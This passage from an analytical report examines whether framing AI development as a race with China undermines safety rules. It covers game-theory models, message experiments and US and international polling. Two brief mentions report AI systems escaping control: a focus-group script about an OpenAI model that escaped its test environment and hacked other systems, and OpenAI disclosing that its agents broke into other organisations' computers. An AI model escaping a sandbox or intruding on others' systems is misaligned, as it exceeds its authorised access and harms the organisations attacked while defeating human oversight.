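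In this way, race framing could become self-fulfilling without any change in technology, payoffs or hostility. This could not happen in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would race whatever they believed about each other. Someone who says that race talk only describes what is happening anyway is therefore assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a fuller account of trust. In its model, two companies advance a technology until each decides to stop for good, and the chance of a disaster that ends all profits depends on how far the leader has gone. Suppose another month of progress would raise all future profits by 2 per cent. A company has reason to continue if the chance of disaster in that month is 1 per cent, but if the chance is 3 per cent, it prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too.

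Competition between two companies has a limit if each knows that the other is rational and sees immediately when the other stops. A company that stops once the risk has become too great knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If news of a stop arrives slowly, the limit can disappear, because whichever company stops first may wait a long time for the other to follow. Both may then continue until disaster is certain.

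Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each company suspects the other might never stop, whatever the danger. If trust is low, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change alone) ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Advocates of racing describe China much like the company that never stops, so their description could by itself move a country from moderate trust to low trust.

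Better monitoring usually helps, but not always. At moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. Fudenberg and Koh's finding is about information on whether a rival has stopped, so it is compatible with the finding that information about a rival's strength can be dangerous. An agreement could let inspectors check whether a company has stopped while revealing as little as possible about how strong it is.

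Some company heads have stated preferences that fit a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These statements did not commit either man to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either would do.

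### The case against holding back alone

Many people accept that a mutual pause would be better but still think their own country should race. After the Future of Life Institute called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the think tank pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

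A larger danger does not necessarily weaken the case for racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be if the winner gains a large advantage. Chicago's economists help explain how this can happen. If a rival is going to take the risk anyway, you face the catastrophe whether or not you race, so its size doesn't affect your choice, but you can win the prize only by racing.

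Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion with a model of two states that can either race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. They find four possible situations:

- Both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Each prefers to pause if the other does, as in a stag hunt.
- The leader pauses, but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.
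- Both pause, because a catastrophe would be so bad that racing is not worthwhile even for the follower.

States move towards the last of these as they come to see losing control of AI as more harmful, or as winning brings less of an advantage. Since states act on their perceptions, a message about the danger could make a pause possible, just as a message about the rival could rule it out. The 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants such a pause, but the third situation counts against their own side because it is what the American Enterprise Institute fears.

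Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to do so. They also suggest changing the rival's payoffs, through agreements with inspections and penalties or through deterrence. Under one proposal for deterrence, states would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. They doubt that this would work for long, because better chips and algorithms would eventually make the work possible without large data centres. They add that a threat to bomb a data centre could lead to nuclear war.

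The objection to unilateral restraint is sound when the race is close, the prize is large and the rival will not follow. It is a good argument against a long pause that America would keep to whatever China did, but a much weaker one against an offer to pause if China does, because America would give up nothing until both sides had stopped. The objection also does not show that every precaution would slow the leader too much. Even in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where more caution always means less speed, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of a rival with enmity of 0.5 can choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win. If it chooses 0.4 because it believes that any rule would help its rival, it raises the risk of disaster by 20 percentage points without improving its chance of coming first.

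## Experiments on how race messages change choices and opinions

In the formal models, a race becomes more dangerous when competitors come to hate losing to each other or stop trusting each other to hold back. Very few experiments have tested whether talk of a race changes real people's attitudes in these ways. Apart from some tiny online studies, only two randomised experiments seem to have tested a message about competition with China, and neither measured support for AI safety rules. One tested the American public in 2018 and the other tested state legislators in 2021.

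### A message about staying ahead of China

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on autonomous weapons, surveillance and other systems. A control group of about 500 people read nothing more. Three other groups of about the same size each read one further message:

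- The nationalist message reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked official memo comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risks message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military systems they could not control. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition between nations for AI superiority the likeliest cause of a third world war.
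- The common-humanity message gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and thought that good management could make it a benefit to the world.

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The average scores below are calculated from the published answers and exclude people who said they did not know.

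| Message | Agree: invest more | Disagree: invest more | Average score for investing (−2 to +2) | Agree: cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 0.62 | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 46% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 0.43 | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 0.61 | 51% |

Only the war-risks message had a detectable effect, and only on the statement about investing. The share who agreed with that statement fell by about 3 percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by 6. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an online chapter of the survey from the Center for the Governance of AI, reports a 27 per cent fall in agreement. This is probably a relative fall in the average score, although the scores in the table give 31 per cent, so Zhang and Dafoe may have calculated it slightly differently. They write in their summary that the message "slightly decreases"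 support.

Even this small effect may be due to chance. With three messages and two statements, there were six comparisons with the control group. If no message had any effect, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5 per cent test. The war-risks and common-humanity messages also open with the same paragraph, yet only one of them changed opinions. If the effect is real, it must come from the quotations, which is possible because Musk blamed competition between countries while Hawking talked about AI in general.

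The nationalist message, the one closest to what politicians say, did not increase support for military AI. This is some evidence that race messages are less persuasive than the people who use them hope. But the control group had also just read that an arms race was beginning, and the statement about investing mentioned falling behind China. Zhang and Dafoe therefore compared stronger race framing with weaker race framing, so their experiment cannot show how people respond when they first hear of a race.

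The groups were also rather small. The margin of error on the difference between two of them is about 6 points either way, so the nationalist message could have raised agreement by 4 or 5 points without the survey detecting it. Many respondents may also have believed the message already. In another part of the survey, 53 per cent of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46 per cent of those asked about America said the same of American research.

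People did not treat military investment and cooperation as alternatives. The correlation between support for the two was only −0.05 overall, and −0.12 in the war-risks group, according to the Center for the Governance of AI. Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing longer messages, such as opinion articles or videos, that explain how investing in military AI makes cooperation less likely. They also wanted to know how people respond to accurate information about the two countries' capabilities.

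### The same question before and after China

America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) reports a much larger change. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates and Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich, surveyed 2,000 registered voters online from 11 to 14 May 2024.

The pollsters first asked whether voters preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limit its development. They then asked two questions about China. In one, they told voters that slowing AI development in the United States could make China and its Communist Party the world leader, and asked whether that or rapid American development was the greater risk to Americans' safety. 43 per cent chose the risk from China and 36 per cent chose rapid American development. In the other, they asked how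 much voters trusted the Communist Party to keep to an international agreement limiting AI, and 74 per cent had no trust at all. The pollsters then repeated the opening question, adding "Now" at the start.

Support for limits had fallen from 66 to 50 per cent, and support for developing AI as quickly as possible had risen from 19 to 33 per cent. The sponsor describes this as 14 per cent of Americans changing their opinion, but that is a net figure. If some people moved in the opposite direction, more than 14 per cent changed their answer.

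Sampling error is far too small to explain the change, so something about the sequence of questions must have caused it. Without a control group, it is hard to say what. The China questions may have persuaded people. Some may have guessed that the pollsters wanted a new answer, since the question was repeated with "now" in front. Others may have kept the same views on limits but, after hearing that slowing down could put China in the lead, thought the repeated question was about whether they would accept that outcome.

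The results by age help a little:

| Generation | Say Chinese leadership is the greater risk | Want AI as quickly as possible, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby boomers and older | 49% | 14% | 30% |
| Generation X | 44% | 16% | 36% |
| Millennials | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Generation Z | 23% | 34% | 35% |

Generation Z voters were the least worried about China and hardly changed their answers, though more than half of them still preferred limits and so could have switched. If repeating the question were enough to change people's answers, young voters should have changed theirs too. This suggests that the content of the China questions mattered. The evidence is weak, because the sample included only about 300 voters under 30, and older people may be more inclined to give the answer they think a pollster wants.

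Control groups would have settled much of this at little expense. The pollsters could have asked two more groups the same question twice, putting two questions about an unrelated topic in between for one group and two about AI accidents for the other. Comparing the groups would have shown how much mentioning China changed people's answers.

The poll also tested an unusually favourable version of the argument. Voters heard that a slowdown could give China the lead, and the next question invited them to dismiss the main alternative, an international agreement. They did not hear that limits might slow development only slightly, or that China might have its own reasons to want an agreement. Even so, the sponsor, America's New Majority Project, was fairly modest about the result. It wrote in its advice on using the data that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions" but that rapid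 development was still a minority position.

Support for AI regulation can also persist after people hear an argument against it. In a survey that the University of Maryland (2025) described shortly after the Action Plan appeared, Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals to regulate AI. Polls that ask people only once about the trade-off between AI safety and keeping up with China, such as Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, cannot show whether mentioning China changed anyone's mind.

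### What legislators clicked on

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails. Each email emphasised either technological competition or ethics, and contained either a story, expert information or only background on the think tank.

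One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December, and Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked the links, registered or attended.

Emails with stories increased engagement by 34 per cent compared with the background emails, and emails with expert information increased it by 28 per cent. Schiff and Schiff (2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*) treat the two as equally effective. They also found that the competition and ethics framings did as well as each other, regardless of party.

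The result is evidence against the idea that only competition with China can get politicians to pay attention to AI. It is much weaker evidence of how they would vote, because a click may come from an assistant or from a legislator who disagrees with the message. Two legislators who both read about China with interest could also want different policies, such as subsidies for AI companies or tests of their products. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when few states had any AI legislation for companies to fight over.

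### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied risk-taking to beat a rival, rather than opinions about policy, in 338 people recruited online. Han had earlier worked on the evolutionary model of AI races.

Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time as the other. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied shared the prize.

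The danger was a setback, in which a player lost everything they had earned in the game. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine therefore had a 60 per cent chance of losing everything if the maximum was 90 per cent, and about a 7 per cent chance if it was 10 per cent.

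Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance a prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no difference. They also predicted that people who liked risk, as measured by an earlier choice between gambles, would choose Unsafe more often. The data did not support this either.

They then looked for other patterns and found most clearly that players responded to each other. When the two were level and a player had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

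The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe in one version of the analysis, a result that was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). In another version, the effect was slightly smaller and not significant (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a cautious opponent, the estimates instead link being ahead to slightly *more* risk-taking. "Falling behind drives unsafe development" is therefore too strong a summary. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

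The game also had no condition in which people played without a rival or a prize, so the results cannot show that competition made them less careful. As in Han's earlier model, the setback harmed only the player who took the risk. The experiment also didn't vary what players heard about their opponents. Players knew exactly where their opponent stood and what that opponent had just done, whereas governments don't know this about their rivals.

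Even so, the game suggests testing whether a message that Chinese laboratories are skipping precautions does more damage than a message that they are catching up. It could if people mainly copy a rival's recklessness. Most race rhetoric combines the two messages, so an experiment would have to separate them.

### How much any message about AI changes opinions

Experiments on other messages about AI indicate roughly how large an effect to expect. In May 2024, an experiment with 3,165 Americans used mock news articles of about 400 words. One described the benefits of AI for health, jobs, public safety and education, and another described the risks in the same areas. A control group read only a short definition of AI.

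The article on risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, or about 11 per cent of the scale's range. The article on benefits raised it by 0.24 points, or 4 per cent. By the same measure, Zhang and Dafoe's war-risks message lowered support for military investment by about 5 per cent. The article on risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the article on benefits did not detectably lower it.

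These effects may be slightly off, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The remaining readers may have been more attentive than the control group. Each article also combined many arguments, so it is impossible to tell which of them changed opinions. But the results suggest that a full article can change opinions more than a paragraph can, and that warnings change them more than promises do.

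Promises about AI sometimes reduce support for regulation too. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. A race message combines a warning about losing with a promise about winning. Neither of these experiments mentioned a foreign rival, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of a race message.

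### Crisis scenarios and focus groups

In one of the small online studies, 42 members of a chat group estimated the chances of various kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next century. About half of them first imagined being the American president, learning that a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, and having to decide whether to order a military strike. In this group, 38 per cent ordered the strike. The group then rated cooperation 5 to 9 percentage points more likely than the other participants did, depending on the question.

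A later test of a similar scenario, on about 40 Americans, did not reproduce the finding that a frightening story about China made people expect more cooperation. It found no significant change in attitudes to cooperation, but support was already so high in both groups that it had little room to rise. The most striking result was that 90 per cent of conservatives ordered the strike, compared with 20 per cent of liberals, though with so few people these figures could be far off.

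Campaigners test messages too, usually in focus groups. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran "dial tests", in which participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each line. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting chips and using them against America. Some conservative men feared that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

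Worry about China can make people want limits that apply to China, rather than turn them against limits. Voters in the May 2024 poll could not give that answer because the pollsters offered only a choice between speed and limits at home.

Engagious had more success with a real accident than with expert warnings. Its first script cited the fears of AI company heads, which had little effect on conservatives. Its second described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and many participants were horrified. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, had no control group and gives no sample sizes. It was also looking for the best case for safety rules. The opposing script, which relied on promises about health, food and the economy, did badly, but it may not have been the best that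 opponents could offer.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured how a message about racing China changes support for AI safety rules, compared with no such message. None seems to have tested a race message on Chinese respondents either, though two studies of related subjects have surveyed them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to judge packages of AI rules with randomly varied features. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about military AI. People who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support its military use, which the researchers had not expected. This is a correlation, but it is a reason to test whether frightening messages about AI can increase support for an arms build-up as well as reduce it.

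A decisive experiment would randomly give people one of five texts of equal length. The first would describe AI without mentioning any country. The second would give accurate facts about Chinese progress without mentioning winning or losing. The third would present the same facts as a race that America must win. The fourth would repeat the third and add a reply, for example that America could offer to slow down only if China did. The fifth would describe an AI accident. Everyone would then answer questions that don't mention China, such as whether companies should have to test new models before release and whether data centres should get faster permits, followed by one on whether America should pause if China agreed to. The researchers would ask again two weeks later to see which effects had lasted. Comparing the second and third texts would matter most, because it would separate the effect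 of the race framing from the effect of learning that China is good at AI. The researchers would also run a version in China with America as the rival, and another with legislators and their staff.

The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 in all for one country, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point change in support. With groups of 500, like Zhang and Dafoe's, researchers would miss a change of that size about two times in three. Congress has too few members for such a test, so researchers would have to rely on state legislators and staff, as Schiff and Schiff did. In China, people might hesitate to tell a pollster that their government should slow down, so the difference in support between groups would be more informative than the level of support.

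## What surveys find among the public and policymakers

Many Americans want the US to lead in AI and also want rules for it. In one 2025 survey, 72 per cent rated US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10 for importance. In another that year, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if AI then developed more slowly. Both sides of the policy argument can therefore quote a large majority. The polls seem to contradict each other partly because pollsters differ in what they ask people to give up.

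### How much Americans want to lead

The 72 per cent comes from RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). It funded the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts. RAND concluded that the public gave a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest America must win.

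Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. In it, 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, 34 per cent said it was somewhat important, and 22 per cent said it was not too important or not important at all.

Much of the difference depends on the cut-off the analysts chose. RAND's 72 per cent includes people who answered 6, which is one step above the midpoint of the scale and closer to "somewhat important" than to "very important". If only a 9 or 10 counts as strong support, RAND's figure falls to about 44 per cent, almost the same as Pew's. That cut-off is also arbitrary, but the two surveys may well have measured much the same opinion.

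Support for an American lead also varies a lot between groups. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats called such a lead extremely or very important. The figures were 56 per cent for people aged 65 and over and 26 per cent for those under 30. RAND found that people who said they were more familiar with AI products cared more about American leadership, but were no more worried about China leading. RAND infers that many Americans mainly want the opportunities the technology offers, and that worry about a Chinese lead comes from their general view of China. This is plausible, though people who like new technology might both try more AI products and want their country to be good at AI.

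In September 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked about several aims for government policy on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this of protecting workers. About half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, the lowest share for any of the six aims in the article.

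### When people have to choose

Survey respondents can call a lead in AI important without weighing any downside. Trade-off questions add one, and the results depend on how the pollster describes it. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report such a question from the polling company Gallup, and Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports another, from March 2025. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, and Napolitan News Service report two that mention China.

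| Source | In favour of caution | In favour of speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as fast as possible, even if this means fewer such rules | 80% to 9% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Have strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if innovation slows | Have fewer rules, to help innovation and competitiveness, even if risks grow | 62% to 20% |
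| Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, to manage risks to the US | Advance rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | The bigger risk is letting companies develop AI with limited regulation | The bigger risk is strict regulation that might let countries like China lead the world | 43% to 33% |

Gallup's wording makes caution easy to choose. The rules sound as if they already exist, so the alternative means removing protection, and the only drawback given for keeping them is slower progress. Fox mentioned China only as a reason to hurry and didn't tell voters that a careful approach could put China ahead. Napolitan's question did include that risk, and the side worried about weak regulation won by only 10 points.

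The Napolitan question also differs from the others in asking which risk is bigger rather than what the government should do. About a quarter of voters chose neither. In April 2026 Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that could mean giving up the American lead to China, and a majority still preferred them, so stating the loss does not always remove majority support for rules. Republican support may have weakened, though. A majority of Republicans had supported strict rules in March 2025, when the stated downside was slower innovation, but in 2026 Change Research said only that more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. Because a year had passed and the wording had changed, this is only weak evidence that mentioning China reduces Republican support. None of these pollsters randomly gave different wordings to different people in the same survey, which would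 have shown whether mentioning China made the difference.

Most respondents to the Gallup survey wanted both safety rules and an American lead in AI. Eighty per cent favoured safety rules even if they slowed development, and 79 per cent said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 per cent must have given both answers. These answers conflict only if safety rules would make America lose its lead, and Gallup's question did not include that condition. It also did not specify how much slower development would be. Someone willing to wait a month would have given the same answer as someone willing to wait ten years, so these polls do not show how much of a lead voters would give up for safety.

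### Sponsors

Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of the National Security Commission on AI. Few organisations have done more to promote competition with China, so it had little reason to want an 80 per cent majority for rules that slow AI down. This makes the result more believable, though the question's favourable wording probably still inflated the figure.

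Polls by other sponsors also seem to support the sponsors' positions. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants to protect copyright, paid for a poll described by Jones (2026) in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. The headline compares levels of support for separate statements, which does not show that anyone would choose guardrails over beating China. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for safety rules, reports in *The AI Safety Majority* that only 16 per cent of voters would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20 per cent would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

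Poll sponsors can influence the size of a majority by choosing the question, and they certainly influence the headline. But groups with opposite interests have found more support for limits than for maximum speed. Even America's New Majority Project, which was testing the Chinese threat as an argument for speed, found that half of voters wanted limits after hearing about the threat. TIME had already reported in 2024 that most voters doubted the case for racing China without rules at home.

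### Polls since September 2026

By the autumn of 2026, American voters had heard leaders of AI companies call for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and had heard President Trump resist one because he thought China would gain. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

The AP-NORC poll, which ran from 24 to 28 September, found that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Among Republicans, 54 per cent said too quickly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, while 9 per cent were opposed. Given four options for the pace of development,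 30 per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Together, these groups make up 77 per cent, 13 points more than the share who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly. Quinnipiac's option to stop included a reason and a condition for starting again, which may have made it more attractive.

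In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66 per cent support for more regulation, up from 60 per cent in December 2025. Navigator is a progressive project that advises on political messages, but its figure for Republicans, 61 per cent, is broadly consistent with the other polls.

The president's argument about China had evidently not persuaded most people that AI development should speed up, but it may have persuaded some. The accidents were pushing opinion toward regulation at the same time, and support for regulation might have risen by more than six points without the president's argument.

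Large majorities also put little pressure on politicians if voters care more about other issues. According to Navigator Research, Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but still rank it below inflation and the economy. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the rest were split. A senator who votes against a popular safety rule may therefore lose few votes over it.

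### Who people think is ahead

Tests of AI models put the best American ones several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but most Americans do not know this. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 36 per cent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 per cent said the United States was, 18 per cent thought the two were about equal, and 33 per cent were not sure. AI chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to put China ahead, at 36 per cent each.

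A poll published the same month found almost the reverse. The London consultancy Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and Politico reported the results. According to Futurism, 51 per cent of Americans surveyed thought their own country was leading, 24 per cent thought China was, and 25 per cent did not know.

These three shares add up to 100 per cent, so Public First seems not to have offered "about equal" as an answer. This explains only part of the gap. Even if everyone who told Pew that the countries were equal had picked America, along with the extra 8 per cent who were unsure, America would have reached 38 per cent, not 51. Public First also asked about "capability and innovation", which may have made people think of famous American companies. Gallup's 2025 result is closer to Pew's: 22 per cent said America was falling behind, 12 per cent that it was moving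 ahead and 34 per cent that it was keeping pace. Many people probably have no firm opinion and make one up when a pollster asks.

In Pew's data, Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead in AI, by 43 to 30 per cent, but much less likely to think an American lead is very important. This shows that believing China is ahead and caring about it are separate things. It also counts against the idea that news of Chinese progress makes voters want to speed up, although the parties differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot rule out such an effect on individuals.

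People abroad are more inclined to give China the lead. It came first in 11 of Public First's 15 countries, the exceptions being Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a "clear majority" for China in all 11. But Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* says that at least 40 per cent held this view in Canada, Britain and France, which suggests that in some countries China was only the most common answer. Public First did not poll in China. (It also has no connection with Public First Action, an American political group, as GZERO Media (2026) points out.)

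In the adoption race, reputation might matter more than test scores, because a government choosing an AI supplier may go by what it has heard. But a reputation for capability does not always bring trust. The Next Web reports that people trusted models from their own country most, followed by those from Japan, which makes none of the leading models, and then those from the United States. China attracted both strong trust and strong distrust. Most of those who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

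### Choosing between packages of rules

People asked directly to choose between safety and speed may give the answer that sounds respectable. A conjoint experiment makes this less likely by asking them to choose between packages of several features that vary at random. If a feature does not matter, packages with it win half the time. If they win more often, people must prefer the feature itself, because the rest of the package is random.

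For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals differed in three ways:

- whether the purpose was to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation;
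- whether governments or technology firms would write the rules;
- whether the rules would be national or international.

Safety had the largest effect on support. Proposals to protect people won about 56 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent for proposals to strengthen innovation, a gap of 12 points. Respondents also preferred rules written by government to rules written by firms, and international rules to national ones, but these gaps were only about a quarter as large. The least popular package combined innovation, rules written by firms and national regulation, which Lundgren and Tallberg consider close to current American policy.

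The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weakest in India and China. In China it was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was significant without the weights that correct for who took part. About 39 per cent of respondents failed a strict attention check, but excluding them made little difference to the results.

Respondents in the two countries supposedly in the race were the least interested in international rules. People in the other five countries preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, especially for AI in warfare, where international rules were otherwise most popular. Rivalry could explain this, since people in a leading country may think international rules would hold it back. But Chinese respondents also had the strongest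 preference for government authority, so they may simply want their own government in charge. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

The survey is also weaker evidence about views of the race than it seems. The proposals offered "technological innovation" but never mentioned a lead over another country, so Americans could choose safety without accepting that they would fall behind China. Because every proposal was a form of regulation, people who wanted none had no way to say so.

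### Working with other countries

Americans' support for cooperating on AI depends on who the partners are. In the Gallup survey, 42 per cent wanted America to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 per cent with a few close allies and 14 per cent alone. In May 2026 Fox News asked voters to choose between acting independently and coordinating with "other countries", which could mean Britain or China. They split almost evenly, with about 6 in 10 Democrats choosing coordination and 6 in 10 Republicans choosing independence.

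*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 Americans whom they would trust to oversee the most powerful AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, a private company, a partnership between government and business, a partnership of several countries, and no oversight. The two partnerships were the most popular, although the same people had earlier rated American dominance as very important and Chinese dominance very unfavourably. People can therefore want America to win and also want several countries to oversee AI. However, a partnership of several countries need not include China, and support might fall if it did.

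### Policymakers and other elites

There is very little survey evidence about the people who decide whether to export chips or test frontier models. Lundgren and Tallberg compared "elite" respondents with others, but they defined elites as people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job. That definition doesn't depend on having a role in policy, so it would include a successful dentist and might exclude a poorly paid legislator. The elite group had 1,632 people, while 6,446 respondents had none of the three characteristics.

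Elite respondents' preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker than other respondents', a large difference given that the whole sample preferred safety by 12 points. Their preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger, and their views on international rules did not differ detectably. If policymakers resemble this group, they may be more receptive than the public to the argument that caution holds back innovation.

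Part of the difference between elites and everybody else may come from the mix of countries. The top income band included 48 per cent of Indian respondents and 35 per cent of Chinese ones, compared with about 13 per cent of Americans, Britons and Germans. The elite group therefore probably contained many people from India and China, the two countries with the weakest preference for safety, one of which also had the strongest preference for government authority. Elites differed from everybody else on the same two preferences. Lundgren and Tallberg call the comparison exploratory and do not mention adjusting it for country.

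Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most favoured government oversight of AI, and support among Republicans rose to a majority between the two surveys. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The timing suggests that ChatGPT contributed to the change, but much else happened that year, and the surveys cannot show whether worry about China strengthened or weakened support for rules. Local officials also have no say over chip exports and receive fewer intelligence briefings about China than senators do.

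No one seems to have published a survey in which members of Congress, federal officials or their Chinese counterparts had to choose between safety rules and a national lead in AI. When Schiff and Schiff emailed state legislators, they measured interest in a webinar, not opinions. Members of Congress tend to leave surveys to their staff, and Chinese officials could hardly tell a foreign researcher that their government should slow down.

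This gap matters because race framing could affect policy without changing public opinion if it persuades a few hundred people in Washington and Beijing. Surveying them would help, but an official who names China as the main reason to oppose a safety rule might have opposed it anyway.

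## How the argument was used in fights over American AI rules

Many official decisions on American AI rules are public, as are the arguments officials heard and the reasons they gave. Those reasons may not be the real ones, so in each case it helps to look at what other pressures favored the same decision.

### California's SB 1047

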